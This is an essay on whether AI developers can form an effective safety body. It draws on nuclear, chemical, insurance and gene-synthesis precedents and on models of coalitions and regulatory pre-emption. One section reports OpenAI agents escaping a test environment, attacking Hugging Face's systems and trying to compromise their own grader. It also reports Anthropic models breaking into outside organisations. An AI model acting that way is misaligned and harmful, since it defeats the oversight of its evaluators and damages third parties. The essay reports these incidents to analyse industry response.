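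The oil spill commission treats the episode as the moment when INPO acquired real authority, which seems right. The episode also shows how long a utility that refused to improve could resist peer pressure. INPO ordinarily shared its grades only with the utilities' executives and site managers, but it met the NRC four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants. A chief executive who ignored colleagues in private therefore still faced an agency that could revoke the plant's licence.

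### The safety record

American nuclear plants improved a great deal. In evidence that World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (2010) summarises, INPO's president compared a typical reactor of the 1980s with one of 2010:

| Measure | 1980s | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | 91% |
| Automatic shutdowns a year | about 7 | 0 |
| Routine radiation exposure of workers | | one-sixth of the earlier level |

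It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused, because every utility joined and there are no non-members to compare with members. The NRC was also active. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits both federal officials and the industry with helping to write the stringent standards that followed the accident. Operators had a commercial reason to improve too, because a reactor running at 91 per cent of its maximum produces 44 per cent more electricity to sell than one running at 63 per cent.

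INPO also missed problems. Greenpeace opposed copying INPO in the oil industry and pointed to its lack of public transparency and to a serious near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which came to light in 2002. The secrecy makes outside assessment difficult, though it may also be why plants are frank with their inspectors.

Rees, who drew on well over 100 interviews, considers INPO a powerful force for change. Interviews are better evidence of how INPO worked than of how many accidents it prevented. But in its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to close plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular safety problems. INPO therefore probably deserves a substantial share of the credit, though the NRC's licensing power backed it up.

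### Rivals' share prices in the chemical industry

The chemical industry offers a cleaner test of common fate because it has many firms and many accidents. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. American chemical companies responded with a common code, Responsible Care, and began issuing its elements in late 1989. Barnett and King examined whether an accident at one company lowered the share prices of others, and whether this effect changed after Bhopal and again after the code.

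Their sample covered 735 firms with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. They found 359 possible accidents in news reports and could establish the date, place, size and responsible firm for 123. They narrowed these to 92 by removing Bhopal itself, accidents that injured nobody, and accidents that coincided with other important company news, such as a change of leadership.

For each firm they estimated how its shares normally moved with the market during the 254 days before an accident, and used this to calculate

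abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return),

where *a* and *b* describe the share's usual behaviour. Adding up the abnormal returns over five days gives the part of the price change that the market as a whole doesn't explain. The firms that had the accidents lost about 1 per cent on average. For other firms with a facility in the same branch of the industry, the average accident had these effects:

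| Period | Rivals' loss |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | about 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and the code | about 1.1% |
| After the code | negligible |

In the middle period, rivals lost roughly as much as the average culprit did over the whole study. Barnett and King checked whether memories of Bhopal had faded by the 1990s, and found that the time since Bhopal added no significant explanatory power. The estimate for the early years is the least reliable, since only about 4 per cent of the 30,751 firm-accident pairs come from before Bhopal. The method measures only investors' expectations, so it can't distinguish fear of lost sales from fear of new laws.

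After the code, accidents at member companies did less damage to the rest of the industry. But members were no better protected from other firms' accidents than non-members, so a company could benefit without joining. Earlier studies had also found that members reduced their pollution no faster than non-members. Barnett and King suggest that the code worked because companies explained their risks to neighbours and officials, which made later accidents less of a surprise.

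When one firm's accident harms the whole industry, firms may be able to protect themselves by reassuring people instead of preventing accidents, and reassurance is usually cheaper. An AI safety body with a busy press office and few inspectors might calm investors as well as one with many inspectors, so its members would have less reason to pay for inspectors.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to exploit weaknesses in software. About 1,200 agents, mostly running an unreleased research model, got out of the closed environment meant to contain them. Hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, and the agents also tried to compromise the system that was grading them. The law firm Holland & Knight calls this the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during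 a structured evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also broken into outside organisations during tests.

People in the AI industry reacted much as people in older industries had. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* calls Three Mile Island the nuclear industry's first significant "wake-up call", a vice-president of Dow Chemical used the same phrase about Bhopal, and Holland & Knight uses it about Hugging Face. But alarm doesn't establish that firms share a common fate. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that at least two developers had a similar weakness, which is a reason for each to repair its own tests. For the two to share a common fate, OpenAI's accident would have to harm Anthropic even if Anthropic's tests had been sound.

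There is little sign that OpenAI's accident damaged the whole industry. The best-documented harm was to OpenAI itself, which paused some of its training, slowed other development and stopped work for a time on its next model, Astra. Competitors that kept working gained time on OpenAI. Those with a better reputation for caution may also have gained customers or recruits, though this would be hard to see in sales figures while demand for AI is growing fast. The Paris call came four months later and has no sanctions, so it barely limited anyone's legal freedom.

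Barnett and King's method can't settle whether one AI developer's accident harms the others either. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in July, and companies such as Google and Amazon have so much other business that a moderate loss on AI might not show in their share prices. A handful of incidents is also a much smaller sample than the 92 accidents Barnett and King studied.

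In their results, investors mostly ignored a rival's accident before Bhopal but reacted to much smaller ones afterward. If the July incident similarly changed how customers and governments see the technology, the effect should appear when another developer has an accident. The evidence so far suggests the incident was more an opportunity for OpenAI's rivals than a loss they shared.

### Why AI developers are weaker hostages

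American electric utilities rarely competed for customers when they founded INPO. A household generally bought from whichever company served its area, so a utility that lent engineers to a struggling plant elsewhere didn't lose sales. AI developers sell similar products to the same businesses, many of which can move at least some of their work to another model. In the invented example, if a rival loses $300 million through shared damage but wins $150 million of new business from the careless developer, its net loss is $150 million, which is less than the $200 million needed to make the common rule worthwhile.

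Competition also makes INPO's methods harder to copy. A third of its inspectors worked for other utilities and joined for a single visit. OpenAI would know that an Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks inside the company would learn things worth a good deal of money to Anthropic.

The kind of accident probably matters too. Trout observes that users can judge everyday reliability fairly easily, so a developer whose model makes up facts or writes faulty code will lose customers to a better one. Business customers have much more trouble assessing the risk of a rare, severe failure. If an AI system disabled a power grid, they might well distrust every developer's agents, and a government might restrict all of them before working out whose precautions were adequate. Common fate is therefore likely to be strongest for the accidents that a safety body would most want to prevent. Developers that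 wait for such an accident to convince them will form the body too late to prevent it.

### Compulsory mutual insurance

A law could create common fate before an accident happens. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, proposes requiring the few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against specified catastrophes. The policies could not exclude risks such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not meet the requirement with a captive insurer, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.

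Trout expects that ordinary insurers would mostly refuse to write policies much above $500 million. He wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, modeled on NEIL, and to threaten them with a compulsory pool of commercial insurers at higher premiums if they don't. Its members would vote for the mutual's board, lend it engineers, share its surpluses and pay for one another's accidents.

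If six equal members of a mutual insurer share a $2 billion claim, each pays about $333 million. Sharing claims gives members a reason to inspect each other, but it also gives each member less reason to be careful. Suppose a precaution cuts one developer's chance of such an accident by two percentage points. If the developer is uninsured and able to pay the whole claim, the precaution saves it an expected $40 million. In the mutual, it saves that developer less than $7 million, and the other five members share the remaining $33 million or so. Economists call this weaker incentive moral hazard, and the mutual improves safety only if inspections, premiums and conditions of cover more than make up for it. Trout argues that mutuals generally manage moral hazard better than investor-owned insurers, because policyholders understand the business and watch each other.

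Critics doubt that anyone can price the risk, since there is almost no record of losses and the technology keeps changing. Trout concedes much of this but replies that an insurer can still require particular precautions before it offers cover and charge more to developers operating on a larger scale, and that a government agency would know just as little. In his survey of past catastrophes, insurers did fairly well with dangers they had identified, such as reactor accidents, but very badly with those they hadn't thought of, such as the long business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic.

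The rule for deciding liability could also weaken the incentive. Under a negligence standard, a developer pays only if it took less care than it should have, and courts often judge this by what the rest of the industry does. An insurer that covers every frontier developer could then limit its losses by keeping the industry's usual precautions modest. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm however careful it was.

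The sums may also be too small to change developers' behavior. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover a major accident. A $333 million share of another developer's claim would presumably influence them even less. If so, the scheme would depend mainly on the insurer's right to refuse cover, because developers could not legally operate without insurance and would have to meet the insurer's conditions or stop.

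That would effectively make a private mutual a regulator, and governments might stop building their own expertise. Trout answers that private and public regulation can strengthen each other, as INPO and the NRC did. But the oil spill commission described how the federal environmental agency stepped back from regulating toxic coal ash after American electric utilities adopted a voluntary plan for handling it. In 2008 an earthen dam in eastern Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

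## How many developers must join, and what outsiders do to the agreement

Three developers can agree on a safety rule faster than ten can, but they leave a larger share of the market free to ignore it. The number of members also affects each member's temptation to cheat. An outsider here is a firm that competes with the members and is not bound by the body's rules.

The work of negotiating grows faster than the number of firms. Three firms form three pairs that might have differences to settle, six form 15, and ten form 45. A secretariat can avoid most of the separate talks by drafting one text for everybody, but unanimous consent still becomes harder to reach as the group grows. If each firm has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a draft unacceptable, a group of three will accept it 73 per cent of the time, a group of six 53 per cent, and a group of ten 35 per cent. Majority voting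 removes the need for unanimity, but a firm that expects to be outvoted may decline to join.

The small number of parties probably helps explain why Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a joint body. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the three had already been working together on safety for several weeks, The Indian Express reported.

### Temptation in a price cartel

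The standard economic model of numbers and cheating comes from price-fixing. Suppose *n* identical firms agree to charge the monopoly price and share the monopoly profit *M* equally. A firm that shaves its price takes every customer and earns *M* for one round. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody earns a profit again. With δ again measuring a firm's patience, keeping the agreement is worth *M*/*n* in every round, or *M*/(*n*(1 − δ)) in total. That is at least *M* when

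δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is 0.67 for three firms, 0.83 for six and 0.90 for ten. It rises because each firm's share of the profit shrinks as the group grows, while the reward for cheating stays the same.

Much of this doesn't apply to safety agreements. A developer that skips a test may reach the market a few weeks early, but it doesn't take all its rivals' customers, so it usually gains less than a price-cutter does. But developers still earn something after a safety agreement collapses, as both firms did in the two-firm game, which makes the collapse a milder punishment than a price war. A skipped test can also stay hidden, whereas buyers notice a price cut at once. The formula is therefore a fair guide only where the winner takes nearly the whole market.

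A safety rule also differs from a price cartel because its benefits can reach every firm in the industry, including those that refuse to follow it, while a cartel keeps its gains for its members.

### A worked example

Suppose an industry has six identical firms. Complying with a safety rule costs a firm 5, and each firm that complies gives every firm, itself included, a benefit of 2, perhaps because accidents that frighten customers become rarer. A firm acting alone would pay 5 to get 2, so it would not comply. If all six comply, each pays 5, gets 12 and is 7 better off.

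| Firms complying | Each complying firm gains | Each outsider gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 7 | none outside |

A coalition is stable if no member would do better by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would do better by joining (external stability). We also assume that the members disband when the agreement no longer benefits them.

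A group of three is stable. If one member left, the other two would each lose 1 by continuing, so they would disband and the leaver would get 0 instead of 1. An outsider has no reason to join, because it gets 6 by staying out and would get 3 as the fourth member. A group of four is unstable because the other three would carry on if one member left, and the leaver would get 6 instead of 3. Groups of five and six are unstable for the same reason. Half the industry therefore complies, and the six firms together gain 21 instead of the 42 they would gain if all complied.

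The three-member agreement is stable only if the remaining two would disband when one leaves. Each member then stays because its departure would end the agreement. If the other two would carry on at a loss, a member could leave and get 4 instead of 1, and the group would unravel.

Every firm would also rather be one of the three outsiders. A firm that announces early and convincingly that it will never join may push the others into joining without it. Meta's refusal to coordinate fits that strategy, but Meta could also be refusing simply because Mark Zuckerberg thinks common rules are a bad idea.

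The example leaves out sales that outsiders win from members. Suppose each outsider also takes 0.5 from every member. Three members would then lose 0.5 each, so the agreement is worthwhile only if at least four firms join. Strong outsiders raise the number of members a body needs to start.

### Barrett's treaties

The economist Scott Barrett developed this reasoning for environmental treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) treats the lack of an outside enforcer, such as a court, as their essential feature. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives the general rule that the stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of complying divided by the benefit that each complier gives. In the example, this ratio is 5/2, or 2.5, so the stable number is three.

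Under this rule, large groups are stable when there is little to gain from cooperating. If compliance cost 11 instead of 5, the ratio would be 5.5 and all six firms would join, because a smaller agreement wouldn't benefit its members. But each firm would gain only 1. When there is a lot to gain, a few members can profit on their own, so the rest can safely stay out.

Repetition might seem to solve the problem. Suppose any breach ends the agreement for ever. A firm that breaks a six-firm agreement gets 10 instead of 7 in that round and nothing afterwards, so it complies if δ is at least 3/10. The same calculation for industries of other sizes gives a pattern opposite to the one in a price cartel:

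| Firms | Patience needed in a price cartel | Patience needed in the safety example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.17 |

A larger group has more to lose if its agreement collapses, so the threat of collapse deters even less patient firms. But the size of that loss also makes the threat hard to believe. After a breach, all six firms would do better to forgive it and restart the agreement, and they probably would, since they can talk to each other.

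Barrett therefore asks which punishments the other members would still want to carry out after someone cheated. In the strategy he studies, the cheater makes amends by complying for one round while everyone else stops complying. In a group of six, the five punishers would each get 2 in that round, but 7 if they forgave at once. In a group of three, the two punishers would each get 2, but only 1 if they forgave, so they are willing to punish. A group of four would forgive, so the limit is again three.

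Barrett warns against applying this to companies without care, because firms that may lawfully cooperate can sign a contract and sue a member that cheats. Fines also avoid the forgiveness problem, since the other members lose nothing by collecting them. But a contract binds only the firms that sign it. Barrett's model of membership already assumes that every member keeps the agreement, and half the firms in the example still stay out. Good inspectors and large fines would therefore not solve the participation problem.

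One possible remedy is for the agreement to take effect only when, say, five firms have signed. Each of the five then knows that its refusal would leave everyone with nothing. But if only four signed, they would still gain 3 each by going ahead, and could write a new contract with a lower minimum. A firm that expected this would refuse to sign.

Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to Barrett, this was because industrial countries gained so much from a ban that they would have imposed one alone, and because the treaty threatened non-members with trade sanctions. The Kyoto agreement on climate change copied several features of the Montreal Protocol but made no comparable threat against non-members.

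Such a threat is a form of exclusion power, the ability to deny non-members or rule-breakers something they need to do business. For AI developers, that would most obviously be chips or rented computing. The most powerful potential enforcer is Nvidia, whose chips run the vast majority of AI systems, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. But its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is among the critics of the developers' safety campaign. Competition law would determine whether companies could lawfully withhold supplies from an outsider.

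### Industry agreements and the weakest link

A body with free riders can still reach its goal if its members can make up for them. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two factories. Each earns $100 and emits 10 units of pollution. A factory that cuts its emissions by *x* units loses *x*² dollars of profit. The government wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16, and will tax both factories $4 per unit if they don't achieve this themselves.

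If both factories take part, each cuts 2 units and earns 96. If only one does, it must cut 4 units and earns 84, while the other earns 100. If neither does, each pays the tax and earns 64. A factory stays out if its rival takes part, since 100 is more than 96, and takes part if its rival stays out, since 84 is more than 64. So exactly one factory joins, and the industry meets the target. The cut lowers total profit by 16, rather than the 8 lost if both shared it, because one factory makes the whole cut, including the more expensive reductions.

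Dawson and Segerson then extend the model to many identical firms and again find that some join, the rest earn more by staying out, and the target is met. They also cite a 1997 survey by the European Environment Agency, which found a high degree of free riding by small and medium-sized firms in agreements made through trade associations.

This is encouraging for pollution, where it does not matter which factory removes a tonne. It is much less encouraging for AI, because Anthropic cannot run extra tests to make up for a dangerous model that another company released without testing.

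The incentives change when one careless firm can cause the whole harm. Suppose each of the six firms gets its benefit of 12 if all six comply, and nothing otherwise. A member that leaves saves 5 but loses 12, so nobody wants to free-ride and a complete group is stable. The group is also fragile, because five firms that comply without the sixth lose 5 each. One firm that thinks the danger is exaggerated, and values safety at 4 instead of 12, can therefore stop the whole agreement.

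AI developers probably face both situations. Public trust and shared research on safeguards grow as more firms contribute, so a group can do good even if some firms stay out. A model that would help someone build a biological weapon is closer to the other case, because that person needs only one developer that has left out the safeguards. For that danger, a safety body should focus more on which capable firms are still outside it than on how many have joined.

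### The gene synthesis consortium

Companies that make DNA to order have faced this problem for years. Customers send them genetic sequences, a few of which belong to viruses or toxins that nobody should be able to buy freely. In 2009 several suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol. They compare ordered genes with databases of dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, have an expert examine worrying matches, and refuse orders without a legitimate purpose.

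The consortium has long estimated that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Few voluntary safety bodies cover so much of their market. But capacity is a poor measure of protection, because someone looking for dangerous DNA needs only one supplier that doesn't check. If eight of ten equally large suppliers screen perfectly, a buyer who picks at random has an 80 per cent chance of being refused on the first attempt, but only a 47 per cent chance of being refused by three different suppliers in a row. A buyer who knows which two don't screen will succeed at once. Members can improve these odds by reporting suspicious customers, since each refused order then carries some risk for the buyer.

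A supplier that doesn't screen saves on software and expert time, delivers flagged orders without delay, and never turns away a paying customer. As DNA gets cheaper, screening also becomes a larger share of an order's price unless it gets cheaper too. Ordinary customers probably have only a modest incentive to use such a supplier, because most of them order harmless sequences and a university or drug company has its own reputation to protect. The incentive is strongest for the customers the rule is meant to stop. Laboratories can also bypass the members by making their own DNA on benchtop machines.

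The consortium has little power to exclude non-members because it cannot stop them from trading. Large buyers have more. A 2024 US government framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. Suppliers that did not screen would have lost a valuable group of customers, but an executive order of May 2025 called for the framework to be revised. The consortium's record suggests that a voluntary rule can attract most of an industry when it costs little and reassures good customers. It is weaker evidence that an expensive rule could do the same, and it does not show that 80 per cent coverage is enough when a single supplier can cause the harm.

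### How far behind the outsiders are

The number of AI developers near the frontier depends on where one draws the line. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the three behind the planned Standards Authority. Adding Meta and xAI makes five, and adding Mistral and the leading Chinese developers makes roughly ten. 李佳's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* relays a report that the first round of assessments will probably not include Meta or many open-source developers. They could come under the standards later if their models reached a threshold that the new body would set.

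Many outsiders release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once people have downloaded such a model, its developer cannot add safeguards to their copies or cut off a dangerous user, as a developer that sells access to a closed model can. Users can also train away the safeguards the model came with.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the overall frontier by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated in December 2025 that open-weight models were four to eight months behind. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the estimates partly cover the same models. All three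 predate the models of late 2026 and rest mainly on benchmarks, which may overstate the ability of models trained to do well on them. They still show that the gap is more likely to be months than years.

A lag of that size would let members keep their lead under some rules but not others. With a two-month testing requirement, they would stay ahead of a competitor three months behind. A pacing rule is much more demanding. If members halved their rate of progress and outsiders kept theirs, an outsider three months behind would catch up in six months, and one eight months behind in 16 months. Dario Amodei has written of spending an extra year or two on safety research, which is long enough for either to catch up.

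Outsiders might also slow down, because some of their progress comes from studying the leaders' published work or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. If the leaders slowed down, outsiders would have less to copy and would have to pay for more of their own experiments. The arithmetic therefore gives roughly the shortest time in which outsiders could catch up, unless they speed up when they see a chance to lead.

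Even if every member follows a safety body's rules, those rules may only delay a danger if open-weight developers haven't joined. If the leading closed model becomes able to help with an attack and its developer adds good safeguards, an open-weight model with the same ability and no lasting safeguards may follow some months later. The delay is still useful because it gives software companies time to repair weaknesses and governments time to prepare, but the body shouldn't claim to have prevented the danger.

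### Why Meta, Nvidia and Cohere object

The companies outside the group of three have different reasons for objecting. Zuckerberg wants each developer to be responsible for its own products, and Hoffman (2026) writes in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* that Zuckerberg certainly wants no part of an AI version of the oil exporters' cartel. She also doubts that technology executives could suppress their competitive habits long enough to form one. Meta would have a lot to lose, since a rule written by three companies ahead of it might keep it behind them.

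Nvidia sells chips to developers on every side, so a slower race would probably mean fewer sales. Huang's stated objection, however, is to predictions of catastrophe. He called them "irresponsible" and, according to CNA, signalled that he thought they were part of a coordinated campaign. Outsiders can prevent a rule as well as undercut it. 李佳 relays that a White House plan for a joint public and private regulator stalled after Huang and Zuckerberg both objected in public.

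Cohere, a Canadian company that builds models for banks, telecommunications firms and defence ministries, has made the most detailed case. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accepts that AI needs guardrails and calls the leaders' proposal a cartel. He offers two precedents:

- In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms whose bond ratings would count under its capital rules, but never published criteria by which another firm could qualify. The bond issuers paid for their own ratings. By Gomez's account there were still only three such firms 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to bad mortgage securities.
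- In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition law. They had argued that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them.

The example of the rating firms is more about evaluators than developers, but part of the plan raises the same concern. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as one of its evaluators. An evaluator with a client that large has a reason to keep it happy. The carmakers' case is closer to Cohere's fear that established companies will use a real safety problem to decide who may compete with them.

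Gomez competes with the companies he criticises, so his argument deserves the same suspicion as theirs. But he doesn't oppose all rules. Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, report his view that the public and government should provide solutions, in consultation with industry, and that countries should coordinate them. Two months later, Cohere also signed the Paris call, along with two of the companies he had accused.

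### The cartel charge

When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, it argued that if only some developers hold back, the least careful set the pace. The three leaders have the same reason to bring outsiders under their agreement. Amodei, quoted in The American Conservative, says that regulation is the most effective way to pace development because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". This is the participation problem in the six-firm example, and a law is one of the few ways to solve it.

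Critics see the same proposal as a way of raising rivals' costs. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that Anthropic volunteered to admit outside evaluators and then asked governments to require them of its competitors. A burden that a company has accepted voluntarily becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone else. The article cites the economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists", an alliance of moral campaigners and people who profit from a ban, and argues that Anthropic plays both roles.

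Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, expressed a similar suspicion. According to the Indian Express, he said that companies that ask for both regulations and an antitrust exemption are "asking for barriers to entry". He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

The size of the burden depends on how the rule allocates costs. Suppose an evaluation costs every developer $20 million. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 20 per cent for one with $100 million, which could keep the smaller company out of the market. The leading developers would gain from such a rule even if they sincerely wanted it for safety. Critics therefore give too much weight to the leaders' motives and too little to the design of the rule.

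Applying the rule only above a published capability threshold would answer much of this objection. A small company whose models stayed below the threshold would pay nothing, while a rich competitor close to the frontier could afford the test and would be the outsider best able to undercut the members. Outsiders would still need some say over the threshold, because a body of three leading developers could set it just low enough to cover any company that was catching up with them.

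Open-weight models are harder to accommodate. A rule requiring every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model has a sound safety purpose, but a developer that publishes its weights cannot comply. Above the threshold, the rule would effectively ban open release and remove a cheap competitor to the leaders' closed products.

The leading developers disagree about open-weight models. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that OpenAI, Google and Cohere signed a letter supporting them, and that Anthropic was the main exception. Anthropic's Amodei agreed with the letter's claim that such models widen access and strengthen competition, though his company seems likely to keep its own models closed. A cartel against open models would need OpenAI and Google to act against their public position, which would be possible but awkward.

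Firms that dislike the leaders' rules can also write their own. In August 2026, a month before the plan for the Standards Authority became public, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the SAFE guidelines. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) put the alliance's membership at more than 120. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* explains that when there are several coalitions, stability also requires that no member of one wants to switch to another. Otherwise, a developer that found one body's tests too expensive could move to a body with lighter rules and still tell customers it followed an industry safety code.

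## How the threat of regulation produces self-regulation

A developer that would rather stay outside a safety body, or join whichever one has the lightest rules, may reconsider if it expects the government to impose something worse. Economists call it pre-emption when firms restrain themselves so that legislators won't regulate them. This is different from federal pre-emption in American law, where a federal law overrides state laws.

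The economists' argument has three premises:

1. A law is likely if the firms do nothing.
2. The law would cost them more than rules they write themselves.
3. Writing their own rules makes the law less likely.

The legislative threat is the probability, as firms see it, that a costly law will come if they do nothing.

### What firms will pay to avoid a law

Self-imposed rules are worth the law's cost to the firm multiplied by the amount they reduce its probability. For a law that would cost a firm 10, this gives:

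| Chance of the law if firms do nothing | Chance if they write their own rules | Most a firm will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 5 |
| 10% | 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 30% | 2 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.5 |

Firms that face a weak threat will therefore accept only weak rules. A testing regime that cost each firm 4 would be worth adopting only in the top row. A near-certain law also gives firms little reason to regulate themselves, as the bottom row shows, because their efforts barely change how likely it is to pass.

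That changes if the law would demand the same precautions. A firm that adopts them early then bears an extra cost only if the law never comes. In the bottom row, its rules save it 10 in 5 per cent of cases, which is worth 0.5 on average, and add a cost only in the 10 per cent of cases without a law. The firm can therefore adopt rules costing up to 5 without expecting to lose money. Developers that think a law is coming have good reason to copy the draft law's requirements into their own rules.

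### Why the public might settle for less than a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain why self-imposed rules could stop a law when the public would prefer the law. Their answer, which they first set out in a working paper of 1998, is that the public has to spend time and money to get one. Their model concerns pollution and has three stages:

1. Firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and cannot go back on the decision.
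2. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to organise. If they do, they pay a fixed cost, and then both sides lobby over how much more the law should require.
3. The firms produce and sell their goods.

Suppose a law is worth 10 to consumers, but organising and lobbying for it would cost them 4. They would gain 6 overall, so firms can prevent the law with voluntary cuts worth less than 10. Cuts worth 6 aren't enough, though, because they would stay in place while consumers lobbied, and the law would add to them. Say the firms offer cuts worth 7, and lobbying would then raise the total to 11. Consumers get 7 if they accept the offer and 11 − 4 = 7 if they lobby, so they have no reason to lobby.

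How much self-regulation firms offer depends on how hard it is for consumers to organise. If it is very hard, consumers will never lobby and firms offer nothing. As it gets easier, firms have to offer more. But if it becomes too easy, deterring consumers from lobbying may cost firms more than losing to them, and firms give up on self-regulation. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that government subsidies for consumer groups can backfire.

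In the model, firms also have a reason to act through a common body. When each firm decides alone, it would prefer that the others make the cuts. Some self-regulation still occurs, because a firm will contribute if its refusal would let the law pass. But in some cases firms would prevent a law only if they acted jointly.

### Toxic chemicals in the American states

To test the theory, Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals that no law restricted. From 1987, American factories had to report their releases of these and several hundred other chemicals, and the government published the figures. Total releases of the 17 fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992.

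They compared states over those six years, measuring releases per dollar of goods shipped by the seven industries that emitted most of the chemicals. They had no direct measure of the threat of regulation, so they used the share of each state's population that belonged to two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. A state with many members already has people who care about pollution and an organisation that can lobby for them.

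Pollution might itself affect membership, for instance if people who care about the environment avoid dirty states. The study therefore first predicted each state's membership from factors such as education, income and voting, then tested whether predicted membership explained releases. States with higher predicted membership released significantly less per dollar of goods, after allowing for population, income, and land and water area.

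This is decent evidence that local pressure reduces pollution, but weaker evidence that fear of a law is the reason, because conservation groups can also embarrass a factory in the local newspaper or turn its customers against it. The study also had no figures from before 1987, so it couldn't measure how much publishing the data contributed. It measured emissions, not joint rules, so it doesn't show that a threat leads competitors to form a body with power over them.

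### When firms keep their promises

A firm that fears regulation can also promise to regulate itself and then do little. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act. They tested whether facilities that had formally committed to self-regulation then improved their compliance, and how this varied with the enforcement around them.

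Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

The finding about threats is a problem for the pre-emption argument, because promises made under threat seem less reliable. However, the sanctions in the study belonged to a law already in force, and a legislature considering a new law may affect firms differently. Regulators also don't choose which facilities to watch at random, so some of the difference may come from the facilities themselves. Still, the study is a good reason to treat recruitment and inspection as separate jobs. The threat of a law may persuade firms to take part, but someone has to inspect them afterwards.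 Promises would also be least useful from the members with the worst records, whose behavior a safety body most needs to change.

### Lobbying against the law instead

Firms can also lobby against a law, which may be cheaper than regulating themselves. If a lobbying campaign cuts the chance of a law from 50 to 30 per cent, no firm would adopt safety rules that have the same effect but cost twice as much. The pre-emption argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that self-regulation averts a law at least as cheaply as lobbying does.

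AI companies have tried lobbying, with poor results so far. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that in May 2026 policy analysts described major technology firms as increasingly pressing Congress for federal pre-emption. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it.

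Pressure to weaken AI regulation sometimes works. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a lighter law in May 2026, while xAI and the US Justice Department were suing over the original. But the national record suggests that developers can't rely on such pressure.

In practice, a company will often both regulate itself and lobby against regulation. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, voluntary pollution cuts reduce what consumers stand to gain from more lobbying and increase what firms stand to lose. If the two sides then lobby over regulation, consumers tend to spend less and firms more. A trade association that can point to a working safety body has a better case against a law than one that can only object to the cost.

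Some firms may want regulation. Innes and Sam (2008) note that voluntary pollution cuts could prompt tighter standards that raise rivals' costs, and critics suspect Anthropic of seeking a similar advantage. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI asks Congress for a federal law that builds on the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and overrides state laws on the same risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the US Commerce Department, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the office missed its deadline.

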